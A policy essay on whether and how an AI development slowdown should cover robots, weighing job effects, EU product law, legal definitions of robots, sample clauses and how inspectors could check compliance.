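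Two other clauses might cover robots by accident. The definition of a data centre includes "equipment" and "other stationary items" used to run AI models at scale, and the bill doesn't define "at scale". A factory full of fixed, AI-controlled robot arms might therefore count as a data centre. The bill also bans exporting products that contain integrated circuits to countries without comparable laws if the buyer would use them to deploy AI models at scale. A shipment of a thousand humanoid robots could fall under this ban, and the company that made the robot bodies would then lose most of its foreign customers.

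*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a pause on AI development to keep humanity safe. The bill might help somewhat with that, but it is poorly suited to protecting warehouse workers because it restricts computing and leaves employers free to install robots.

### What robots have done to employment

The strongest evidence on jobs concerns an older generation of robots. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, used US data from 1990 to 2007 to compare local labour markets that had many workers in industries quickly adopting industrial robots with those that had few. A local boom or slump could affect both robot purchases and employment, so the paper used the pace of adoption in the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of robots. It found that one more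 robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied a similar method to Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), but found that new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing. Workers already in the factories often kept their jobs by taking on new tasks, and most of the harm fell on young people entering the workforce. Robots therefore don't always reduce total employment, and a rule that only restricted layoffs would miss much of the harm.

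Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons between areas. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes a study in which heavy users of AI increased their headcount by 10 to 12 percent relative to similar firms that adopted it more slowly. But growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, and they may be taking customers, and therefore jobs, from their rivals. The same problems would affect any comparison of warehouses with and without robots.

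There are still too few general-purpose robots to measure their effect on employment. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them built for a single repetitive task. They cite a projection that manufacturers will ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026, less than 2 percent of that number. A humanoid that can change tasks might displace more workers than a welding arm does, or fewer if it stays slow and unreliable. The Windfall Trust newsletter reports an argument by Amelia Michael that if factories reorganise their work around industrial robots, those robots will be more useful than humanoids. If that is right, a rule to protect factory jobs would need to cover ordinary robot arms.

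#### Other ways to protect workers

Governments could also help workers without slowing robots. Windfall Trust summarises an Anthropic framework that ties this help to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, workers would get wage insurance and accounts invested partly in AI companies. At 10 percent, unemployment benefits would last longer. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would pay something close to a universal basic income. Anthropic would also support slowing AI development if job losses outpaced the economy's ability to adjust, provided the slowdown applied to every firm.

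A legislator would have to turn that condition into a number. The unemployment rate is a poor choice because, as Windfall Trust points out, people who never get hired may leave the workforce or never enter it, and the rate doesn't count them. Hiring figures would show the problem earlier and include the kind of loss that young Germans suffered.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven economic policies by their effect on people's welfare, their feasibility and how well they would work in different futures. Jacobs and Imas work at Google DeepMind, which, like Anthropic, would benefit from remedies that let it keep selling AI. That doesn't make the remedies wrong. However, their expected gains can be modest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predicted that retraining would raise participation in the American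 workforce by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, if AI progressed rapidly.

### Growth and work under Plan A

A slowdown designed to prevent loss of control may do very little for jobs. In the Plan A scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. The economy grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal but presents the effects it depicts as predictions, so the 8 percent figure is its forecast of what would happen if the slowdown worked.

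The scenario supports people who have lost their jobs with a citizens' dividend, which Astral Codex Ten describes as rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These amounts are hard to reconcile with the growth cap, because the dividend would grow 64-fold in two years while output could only quadruple. Unless the blog's adjustment for falling prices explains the difference, the dividend's share of national output would have to be 16 times larger in 2035 than in 2033.

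The projections depend heavily on robots. Kokotajlo describes AI systems and robots producing goods very cheaply, and large numbers of robots building new apartment blocks. Both require machines that will be able, within about ten years, to do most physical work. According to Windfall Trust, Plan A's economic model also assumes that AI will soon be able to replace human researchers, that work depending on a human touch adds almost nothing to output, and that few practical obstacles will slow the technology's spread.

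Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A's model moves "far too quickly" from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use, integrated into organisations and able to replace almost all labour. He says the model then assumes that those robots can reproduce the machinery that built them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his criticism at length and replies that Plan A's authors have argued for rapid adoption in detail and that he doesn't engage with their reasoning.

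In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects a fully automated economy to double its output roughly every year, close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots. These estimates support Plan A's growth rates once robots can do everything, but they don't resolve the dispute, because Krier doubts robots will reach that point so soon. The robots of late 2026 partly support his view, since general models could barely load a dishwasher in simulation. But robots have improved quickly, and the scenario gives them several more years and far better AI to help design them. Krier's legal and organisational objections seem stronger, because a more capable model does not by itself get a machine approved or reorganise a hospital.

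If robots lagged behind, AI would take office work first and leave most manual jobs in place. Growth would be slower, so there would be less money for a dividend when office workers began to need it. Limiting robots would therefore protect manual workers but make it harder to support everyone else.

AI would still change the labour market if the development of new models stopped completely. Kokotajlo expects that businesses would spend the next twenty years finding uses for existing models, with effects as large as the internet's. A union that wants to protect its members during those years would need limits on how employers use AI, whether or not training stops.

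### The benefits that a slowdown would delay

Robots already do useful work, and most of it would continue during a pause on frontier models. Industrial arms paint cars and assemble circuit boards, warehouse robots sort goods and move pallets, and driverless taxis carry passengers in large cities. Rachman and colleagues also describe four-legged robots, now in early production, that inspect oil refineries. None of these machines stops working if a company cancels its next large training run, and the humanoids in the Mercedes-Benz trial could carry on with the models they have.

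The largest promised benefits are still forecasts. Rachman and colleagues imagine an understaffed care home in 2036, where humanoids carry meals, collect laundry and make beds while the human staff spend time with residents. They quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Three years earlier, he would have answered "probably not in my lifetime". His change of mind reflects real progress, but forecasts of household robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analyst who in 1983 thought the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 promised a robot in every home by 2020.

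#### Elder care and reliability

Care work is particularly hard for robots because small mistakes can injure frail people. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one, it would have to succeed 99.99 percent of the time. Many mistakes would be harmless, such as a badly folded towel, but some would involve hot drinks or medicine.

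Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested whether good behaviour in text carries over to such settings. They gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 carried a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But a care home that relied on written tests could badly overestimate how safe its robots were.

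If robot carers depend on better general models, a three-year pause could move Tan's range from 2031–2036 to 2034–2039. Some people who would have had help in those years would go without. This loss would be serious but uncertain, because the robots might have been late anyway and extra time for testing could make them safer.

#### Dangerous work and labour shortages

Sending a robot into a refinery instead of a person keeps that person out of danger. But robots can make a workplace more dangerous for people who remain in it. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of more injuries in industry after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. A slowdown could therefore delay new hazards as well as safety improvements. Exempting robots that work in places without people would preserve most of the safety benefit.

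Perlo and colleagues also expect future robots to fill farm and factory jobs as working-age populations shrink. Kapanadze (2026), in *Robotize this*, makes the same case and argues that higher productivity lets a society consume more or work less. If an employer can't find workers, a robot replaces nobody, so a rule to protect jobs need not block it. But it is hard to decide what counts as a shortage, because a care home that pays too little will have unfilled posts even if plenty of people could do the work. An exemption could require the employer to have advertised the job at a wage close to the local average.

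Permits would change who benefits from robots. An oil company might pay Plan A's $200,000 per robot to keep people away from a dangerous site, but a public care home probably could not. A cap with tradable permits would therefore need to reserve some for hospitals and care homes, or the uses that supporters of robots emphasise most could be the first to disappear.

### What product safety law already covers

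A country with strong product safety law may still need robot clauses in a slowdown, because existing law covers some risks better than others. Perlo and colleagues compared how American, European Union and British rules address the physical, informational, economic and social risks of ordinary robots, self-driving vehicles and AI agents that exist only as software. They found that the rules best covered physical injury and misuse of data. For all three technologies, they found a serious lack of rules on job loss, inequality and the concentration of power. They covered only civilian uses, so their findings apply to three of the four developers but not to the defence contractor.

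#### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is the law that most directly covers robots. Passed in 2023, it is due to replace the previous rules in January 2027. It deals with physical hazards such as unsuitable materials, missing emergency stops and people getting trapped inside a machine. Perlo and colleagues explain that it requires testing by outside bodies and anticipates machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy. It excludes self-driving vehicles and aerial drones, which have their own rules.

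The regulation forbids a robot to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". That rule is easy to apply to a welding arm inside a cage, but a household humanoid is supposed to go anywhere in the home and do whatever its owner asks. Its manufacturer would have to write a very long definition or restrict what the robot does. Strict enforcement could keep general-purpose robots out of European homes for years, although the rule is meant to prevent accidents.

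Perlo and colleagues find other gaps. Laboratories that test locks and materials have little experience of judging a robot's decisions and few good benchmarks for doing so. The regulation requires that people can correct a machine at all times to keep it safe, but it is unclear whether this means stopping it mid-movement or sending it an update later. Manufacturers must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, whereas the AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. A manufacturer could comply with both rules by keeping the data for a year, though Perlo and colleagues call them contradictory.

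#### The AI Act's delayed duties

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some built into products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A robot firm whose software falls into that group could therefore sell several generations of robots before the requirements apply.

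#### What makes a robot safe

Rachman and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat reliability as central to robot safety, since people can use a robot only if they can predict what it will do. The robot in their care home looks for hazards, considers the possible results of each action, and chooses the safest plan before it moves. This makes safety depend largely on the model's judgement. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for protection that works even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arm cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

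Regulators can test a robot's brake far more easily than its model's judgement. A laboratory can trigger the brake a thousand times and measure how quickly the arm stops, but it can't reproduce every situation the robot might encounter in a home. A good product standard would probably require both kinds of protection and give more weight to the one inspectors can verify. RAND's proposed limits on speed and force rest on similar reasoning.

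Liability law might encourage safe design as well, but the Oxford researcher notes that nobody has tested product liability and consumer law on AI-driven robots. Perlo and colleagues ask who is responsible when a new model runs on an old body. In Britain, a designated organisation, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes legal responsibility for a self-driving vehicle while it drives itself. A similar rule for robots would give an injured person someone to sue even if three companies had supplied the planner, the movement model and the body.

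### Testing products and limiting capability

Product safety law requires a particular machine to be safe enough for its intended use. It generally applies when a company puts the machine on the market, and it doesn't limit the machine's capability as long as it passes the tests. A slowdown limits how capable AI models become or how quickly they improve, including models that nobody has put into a product. The four cases below compare the two approaches, with entries inferred from how such rules usually operate.

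| Case | Product safety law | Slowdown of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A care robot with a small model crushes a resident's hand | Applies: tests can cover grip force and emergency stops | Does not apply: the model is below the threshold |
| A company trains a planner that could run a robot factory but does not sell it | Does not apply: there is no product | Applies if the training run exceeds the limit |
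| An owner installs a much better planner in approved robots | Uncertain: depends on whether the update needs new approval | Applies only if the new model is over the limit |
| A warehouse replaces its pickers with safe, approved robots | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it if the robots use existing or small models |

A single law would not both slow frontier AI development and make robots safe. If a legislature set product tests so strict that no capable robot could pass, companies could still train the models, use them in software and sell the robots abroad. A ban on large training runs would do nothing about a badly designed gripper. Neither law would help warehouse pickers, who would need a rule about how employers use robots.

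Slowdown rules and product safety law could work together most usefully on software updates. A slowdown agreement that delays new models in existing robots could rely on product regulators to approve each major update. China has begun to regulate updates for self-driving vehicles, partly because, as Perlo and colleagues report, a manufacturer could use an update to hide a defect.

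## Writing a definition of the robots to be covered

Which robots a rule should cover depends on its purpose. A rule against hijacking should cover robotaxis, for example, but one meant to stop general-purpose robots from accumulating during a pause need not. Drafters can define robots by their bodies, software, performance in tests, intended use, or some combination. They can also borrow from existing definitions, although those were written for other purposes.

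### Wording to borrow

The current edition of ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2021, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means moved by motors or similar devices. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The control system, both hardware and software, counts as part of the robot.

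ISO's committee wrote its definitions to keep the wording of its robotics standards consistent, not to regulate sales. Its definition of a robot requires "a degree of autonomy" but sets no minimum, so it covers welding arms as well as humanoids. It excludes a remotely steered arm, which ISO classes as a "robotic device", a mechanism that lacks some characteristic of a robot. A slowdown rule based on this definition would cover most of the world's industrial arms but could miss a remote-controlled machine that needed only new software to work autonomously.

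A draft fourth edition, dated December 2025, keeps the definition and adds useful categories. It describes a humanoid as a robot with "body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". A manufacturer could avoid being covered by that description by leaving off the head. "Mobile manipulator", meaning a jointed arm or similar mechanism mounted on a mobile platform, would serve a drafter better because it doesn't depend on the robot's appearance.

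#### Definitions from autonomous-vehicle law

Autonomous-vehicle law is a closer model, since it deals with software that may improve after the sale. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". The result can differ by location and circumstances, so the same car might pass on motorways and fail in city centres.

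This test helps decide which vehicles may receive permission to drive themselves. In a restriction, the word "safely" would perversely exempt a robot that worked alone but often injured people. Requiring both intention and ability would also exempt unfinished robots and robots whose abilities surprised their developers.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses "or" instead. Its *Order to Adopt*, part of a set of rules approved in April 2026, defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at level 3 or above on a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. At those levels, the system does all the driving within stated conditions. The DMV "may rely on any relevant information" to classify a vehicle, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media.

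A long dispute over Tesla shows why a definition's wording matters. Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reports that the state was reconsidering whether its rules covered Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Tesla said the software was driver assistance and needed a fully attentive driver. If the state had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose all their crashes on public roads.

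A 2021 analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society distinguishes between what a system's developer assumes it can do now (its "functional level") and what the developer hopes it will eventually do (its "aspirational level"). California's new wording covers both. Under that wording, a test vehicle's legal status also stays the same when a person is on board to monitor it. Without a similar provision, a robotics company could avoid a limit by hiring people to watch its robots on screens and calling the robots "supervised".

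### Applying the definitions to eight machines

If a legislature wants to stop general-purpose robots from accumulating during a pause, its rule should cover only two of the eight machines in the table below, the humanoid and the plain body that a remote general-purpose model controls. The other six do a narrow range of work whatever software they run.

Definitions based on a robot's body are the easiest to check, because an inspector may need little more than a set of scales. They are also relevant because a robot's form largely determines what it can do, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out. A simple version would cover any machine that travels under its own power and weighs more than 2 kilograms. A US import rule from July 2026 combines a similar weight limit with other conditions, and Consumer Reports notes that it covers robot vacuums, lawn mowers and some toys. A definition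 that also required an arm would exclude most of these but still cover a bomb-disposal robot that a soldier drives by remote control.

A drafter could instead cover machines sold with a learned model that controls their movements. This would exempt a welding arm that runs a fixed program, but it wouldn't separate simple machines from powerful ones. The Stanford review classes early robot vacuums as robots without AI and newer ones as AI. A vacuum that has learned to avoid socks would be covered, while a much stronger machine running ordinary code would not. Limiting the definition to general models would be closer to the legislature's aim, but an inspector can't tell whether a model is general by looking at its code or parameters.

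"Embodied AI" would be a poor legal term too. Perlo and colleagues say the term is partly a marketing technique to distinguish recent products from traditional robotics. They describe embodied AI systems as ones that "learn through perception and action". Read literally, that description could exempt a robot whose model stopped learning before it left the factory.

A capability test most directly measures what the legislature cares about. A rule could cover any machine that completes, without human help, at least half of a varied set of handling tasks its developer has not seen. But such a test would take effect too late. Given how badly general models did at loading a dishwasher, the robots of late 2026 would probably fail, and manufacturers could sell large numbers of them before a software update let them pass. A company could also submit deliberately weakened software for testing.

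Definitions based on use suit safety rules better, because the danger a robot poses depends partly on who is near it. ISO's draft sorts robots by use into industrial, service and medical robots. A rule might cover robots sold for work among patients or the general public. However, the manufacturer chooses the stated use, and a humanoid sold to a factory could later work in a shop.

A combined definition could cover any machine that moves under its own power, has an arm that can handle everyday objects, and can carry out tasks chosen by a general model, wherever that model runs. A definition based on RAND's worst-case combination would exempt robots without enough onboard computing for AGI. Each added requirement narrows the definition and gives manufacturers another way to avoid it.

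The table shows how each definition would work for this legislature. "Correct" means that the definition includes a machine the rule should cover or excludes one the rule should not cover.

| Machine | ISO robot | Body: mobile, over 2 kg | Software: sold with a learned model | Capability test | Use: among patients or the public | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum that has learned to avoid obstacles | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Correct | Wrongly caught | Correct |
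| Fixed welding arm with a set program | Wrongly caught | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Robotaxi | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Correct | Wrongly caught | Correct |
| Delivery drone with learned navigation | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Correct | Wrongly caught | Correct |
| Surgical robot that a surgeon steers throughout | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrongly caught | Correct |
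| Automated laboratory: fixed arms with set routines, experiments planned by a remote model | Wrongly caught | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Humanoid with its own robot model | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrongly missed until its software improves | Wrongly missed if sold for factories | Correct |
| Plain body: wheels, arms and cameras, steered by a remote general model | Wrongly missed if sold alone | Correct | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed until the model improves | Wrongly missed if sold for factories | Correct |

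A different purpose would change these results. If the legislature were worried about hijacking, its definition should cover the robotaxi and the drone, which the combined definition leaves out. If it feared that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, it would want to cover the automated laboratory, which only the ISO definition does. It would probably do better to write a separate rule for laboratories than to broaden the definition of a robot.

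The combined definition's perfect score offers little reassurance, because it is easy to write a definition that fits eight known machines. A manufacturer that wants to avoid the rule will sell a slightly different machine.

### Ways round a definition

#### Selling the body and the software separately

A buyer can make a robot by connecting a body sold without software to a general model sold by another company. In that case, neither company has sold a complete robot. The Stanford kitchen robot was built in much this way.

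To address this problem, California's vehicle rules count anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing autonomous technology as a manufacturer. They also define an "automated driving system service", in which a company supplies a driving system for someone else to use in a vehicle. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added the term "end user" for the vehicle's owner or lessee to distinguish that person's responsibilities from the manufacturer's.

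Making the installer responsible would be less practical for robots than for self-driving cars. Few drivers install their own self-driving software, but connecting a robot to a general model may take only a network connection and some code. Thousands of warehouses and laboratories could count as manufacturers under the law, and regulators could not supervise them all. A slowdown rule should probably place the main duties on the two suppliers instead. The company that makes the robot's body would be responsible for what its hardware allows, and the model company for any service it offers for controlling machines.

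#### Moving the intelligence off the machine

A definition limited to software inside the robot would miss a robot whose planning software runs in a data centre. The UK act avoids this gap for vehicles by defining a vehicle's "equipment" to include software and "any electronic equipment outside the vehicle" that interacts with equipment inside it. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) referred to technology that was "remote and/or on-board". The state's 2026 definition of autonomous mode omits that phrase and instead describes a driving system "equipped to a vehicle", which is less explicit about software that runs elsewhere. The US import rule covers software running "either locally or remotely", according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

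A definition that covers remote software must also specify what counts as control. The UK act defines control as control of a vehicle's motion. California's definition of driving excludes "strategic functions" such as choosing destinations. That makes sense for a taxi, where the passenger chooses the destination and the hard part is getting there. In the Stanford kitchen, however, Astra chose the tasks and their order, while ready-made skills moved the robot. A definition copied from vehicle law could treat Astra's part as strategy and so exclude the most capable model in the system. A robot clause should therefore cover software that chooses physical tasks or their order, even if other software produces the movements.

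#### Shipping a limited robot and upgrading it later

A company could sell a humanoid with software that only lets it push carts, then send an update that enables it to cook. ISO's draft vocabulary defines a "control program" as the instructions that determine a robot's capabilities, and notes that usually only the manufacturer can change it after installation, which gives little protection when the manufacturer plans the upgrade.

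Adapting California's phrase "designed with the goal" to robots would let a regulator classify a robot by the abilities its maker has promised customers or tested in private, as well as those it has when sold. The regulator would need evidence of the maker's intent, which a careful company might keep out of its documents.

Hardware is harder to hide. Adapting the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, Vermeer and colleagues recommend that regulators expect a robot to have only the hardware and software its job requires, and make developers justify anything more. A manufacturer would have to explain, for example, why a cart-pushing robot had five-fingered hands. It might have a good reason, since building one model for many customers is cheaper than building dozens of specialised ones, but by giving that reason it would at least reveal that it expected to sell the robot for other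 work.

#### Calling a general model task-specific

If a rule exempts robotics for specific tasks, as the MIRI draft treaty does, companies will have a reason to describe their models as task-specific. A company could list 400 "specific" tasks, or sell the same general model under separate laundry, kitchen and warehouse labels. It could also train the model to refuse every task outside its list, but the ability to do those tasks might remain, and a customer could recover it with a little extra training.

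A regulator could check for this by testing the model on unfamiliar tasks after letting it practice on perhaps 200 examples, about as many as Google DeepMind's on-device model needs for an unfamiliar robot. The results would show how much work separates the "laundry model" from a general one. The regulator would need a large, changing set of tasks, because developers would otherwise train on them.

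Product names should have no legal effect. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department ruled that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver-assistance features was misleading. Those names exaggerated the product's autonomy, whereas a company trying to avoid a slowdown rule would understate it.

### Two sample clauses

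The following clauses are illustrations rather than proposed legal text. The bracketed numbers are placeholders, and a legislature would have to set the actual values with technical advice.

#### Illustration A: limiting the training of general robot models

> 1. A developer must obtain the regulator's approval before training a general robot model on more than [10,000] hours of robot recordings. Simulated recordings count, as do recordings used to train any earlier model that the new one builds on.
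> 2. A general robot model turns instructions and sensor data into a machine's movements and meets at least one of these conditions: (a) its developer intends it to perform tasks outside a fixed list, or (b) it can perform at least [half] of a set of unfamiliar handling tasks that the regulator chooses, after training on no more than [200] demonstrations of each.
> 3. A model's name and stated purpose do not affect whether this clause applies.

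The definition resembles the Physical AI Safety Institute's description of robot foundation models, which take plain-language instructions and produce commands for handling objects and moving around. The clause counts hours of recordings because robot training runs are too small to reach most compute thresholds and data is the main bottleneck.

If each of OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations contained 40 images recorded at ten a second, they would total about 1,100 hours, well under the limit. A company with a thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 10,000 hours in half a day. The clause would therefore exempt many university projects while covering companies that train on data from large fleets. Simulation weakens this distinction, since a small laboratory could generate 10,000 simulated hours cheaply. A legislature might count each simulated hour as a fraction of a real one.

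The clause gives sensible results for most of the eight machines. A robotaxi company may have millions of hours of recordings, but its model only drives and would fail the handling tasks. The vacuum's model would also fail them, and the welding arm and surgical robot in the table have no learned model. The humanoid's robot model would need approval if its developer exceeded the limit. A model for an automated laboratory might be covered if its developer intended it to operate equipment for any experiment a scientist described, and legislators would have to decide whether they wanted that.

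The plain body is the hardest case to cover. The general model that steers it might have learned mostly from text, images and ordinary video, with too few robot recordings for the clause to apply. If ordinary video such as cooking videos counted, the clause could cover any frontier model that could steer a robot and had trained on enough of it. Leaving such models to a limit on frontier training would be simpler, but that limit would cover only future models, not the one already steering the robot.

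Illustration A would mainly give researchers time to study general robot models before developers made them more capable. It would mostly burden the robotics firm and any frontier company that trains robot models. Manufacturers could keep selling robot bodies, and warehouses could keep replacing pickers with specialised machines.

#### Illustration B: limiting the sale of certain combinations of features

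> 1. Nobody may sell or lease a machine without the regulator's approval if it can (a) travel under its own power, (b) grasp and lift an object weighing [5] kilograms, and (c) carry out physical tasks that a general AI model chooses.
> 2. A machine meets condition (c) if new software, or a connection to a remote model, would let it carry out such tasks without new hardware.
> 3. A company that offers parts for assembly into such a machine must obtain approval as if it were selling the whole machine.
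> 4. A machine is exempt if it accepts only software that the regulator has approved for a fixed list of tasks.

This clause would cover the humanoid and the plain body, even if their makers sold them without any software. It would exempt the robotaxi and the vacuum, including a vacuum with a small arm for picking up socks. The welding arm would be exempt while bolted to the floor, but paragraph 3 would apply if its manufacturer also offered a matching wheeled base. The clause might accidentally cover a drone that could grip a heavy parcel, which a legislature could prevent by limiting condition (a) to travel on the ground. The surgical robot and the laboratory's fixed arms would be exempt because they don't travel under their own power.

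Paragraph 2 stops a company from avoiding the clause by upgrading a robot later or running its model remotely, but it makes the clause very broad. A modern excavator with computerised controls and a grab could meet all three conditions, as could the soldier's bomb-disposal robot and some fruit-picking machines. Paragraph 4 lets their makers avoid the approval process by restricting the software.

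The weight limit causes the opposite problem. Manufacturers could build humanoids that lift only 4.9 kilograms, which would still be strong enough to use many tools and open most doors. A dexterity test would cover these robots, but laboratories would find it harder to perform consistently than a weight test.

Illustration B serves a different purpose from Illustration A. It would slow the accumulation of robot bodies that a future model could control, and the body maker would carry most of the burden. It would not affect robots that customers already own, and it would not make an approved robot safe unless the regulator also tested for safety. Its effectiveness would depend heavily on the software restriction in paragraph 4. If an owner could remove that restriction with a downloaded program, manufacturers could use the exemption to sell the machines the clause was meant to limit.

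## Checking that developers and manufacturers comply

Enforcing either sample clause requires checking facts such as how many hours of recordings a model was trained on or which software a machine accepts. Inspectors can find some of these facts in factories, data centres and sales records. The hardest fact to establish is which software a particular robot is running on a given day, because its owner may be able to change it within minutes.

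### How many sites and machines there are

China's factories contain about 2 million industrial robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan's, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The world total is around 5 million. Humanoids are still rare. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, estimates in *Embodied AI: China's ambitious path to transform its robotics industry* (2026) that China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's production. That implies about 14,000 worldwide, somewhat below the other estimates for that year.

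Robotaxis are even rarer. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled the software in 3,067 of them, and the biggest Chinese operators had about a thousand each. These fleets have probably grown since.

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres started in late 2025 with 13 of the biggest American sites, and a broader definition of a large AI data centre would probably include a few hundred worldwide. A team that inspected one site a day could visit 300 in less than a year. If the team inspected one robot a day, it would need about 50 years to check the humanoids built in 2025 and more than 13,000 years to check the world's industrial robots.

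### Chips and data centres

AI chips are the easiest input to trace because so few companies make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need land, water and a lot of electricity. Cole (2026), in *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View*, describes a University of Virginia tool that maps American data centres alongside these resources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start visiting such sites at once, but they would need permission to enter.

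Much of the information needed to check compliance is already recorded. Electricity companies know which customers draw the most power, and chipmakers know who bought their chips. American rules from January 2026 also require chipmakers to check their customers' identities much as banks do, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Power records can expose an undeclared data centre, but they reveal very little about what its chips are computing.

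#### Plan A's scheme

Plan A's verification scheme uses these records to let the United States and China check on each other without trusting each other. For new chips, factories and buyers register with their governments and accept inspections, and buyers need permission to resell. Auditors then trace existing chips through sales records and by locating large data centres. The owners move those chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other country may inspect.

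Monitoring equipment at each whitesite shows what the chips are doing. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this equipment will be ready in one to two years. Data centres that train AI must also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and let someone confirm that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely.

One way to monitor a site is to limit how much data its chips can exchange. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge volumes of data, far more than chips need to run a finished model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training a model from running one.

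Robots could make this harder, because a planner in a data centre needs their camera images. Suppose inspectors allowed each rack of chips 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. If one robot's compressed video took half a megabyte a second, 20 robots would use up the allowance. Raising the limit for robots would leave more room for hidden training.

### Why the scheme does not show what a robot runs

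Under Plan A, auditors could learn quite a lot about how companies train robot models. If all AI chips were in whitesites, a training run like OpenVLA's would have to happen in one, where auditors could see it.

Checks could still miss robot models trained on gaming hardware. Plan A exempts ordinary computers and phones because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. That reasoning doesn't apply to robot models, which need far less computation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A developer could probably train a robot model on a few hundred of these processors in a rented office without attracting the attention of anyone looking for a frontier project.

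It is harder still to find out which model a robot uses after training. If the planner runs in a whitesite, auditors might confirm which model is answering requests, but they would need the customer's records or the robot's to know that the answers were moving a machine.

If the model runs inside the robot, the whitesite offers no evidence. Plan A would keep new frontier models in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. It would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Robots therefore could not legally carry the newest frontier models, but they could carry older open-weight models and small robot models, which might be enough for most of the jobs a drafter worries about.

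Many Chinese humanoids use Nvidia's Jetson modules as onboard chips. MERICS describes these modules as powerful but limited in memory bandwidth and unable to connect to other chips. That makes them poor at training large models, and American export controls have not focused on them. A treaty on frontier training could reasonably leave them out, but its inspectors would then have no list of robot processors.

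### Robot training data

Some data collection is easy to see. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, builds facilities where robots generate training data, and large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups. An inspector could count the robots and operators at such a site and compare the totals with what the company declares. The centres, the developers and their cloud providers already hold records of the data collection.

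Smaller efforts are much harder to spot. Ten people who each steer a robot for 2,000 hours a year could record the 10,000 hours in Illustration A in six months. At ten images a second and 20 kilobytes an image, the recordings would take up about 7 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A company could also copy another firm's data or, as the Chinese firm Galbot prefers, generate its own in simulation.

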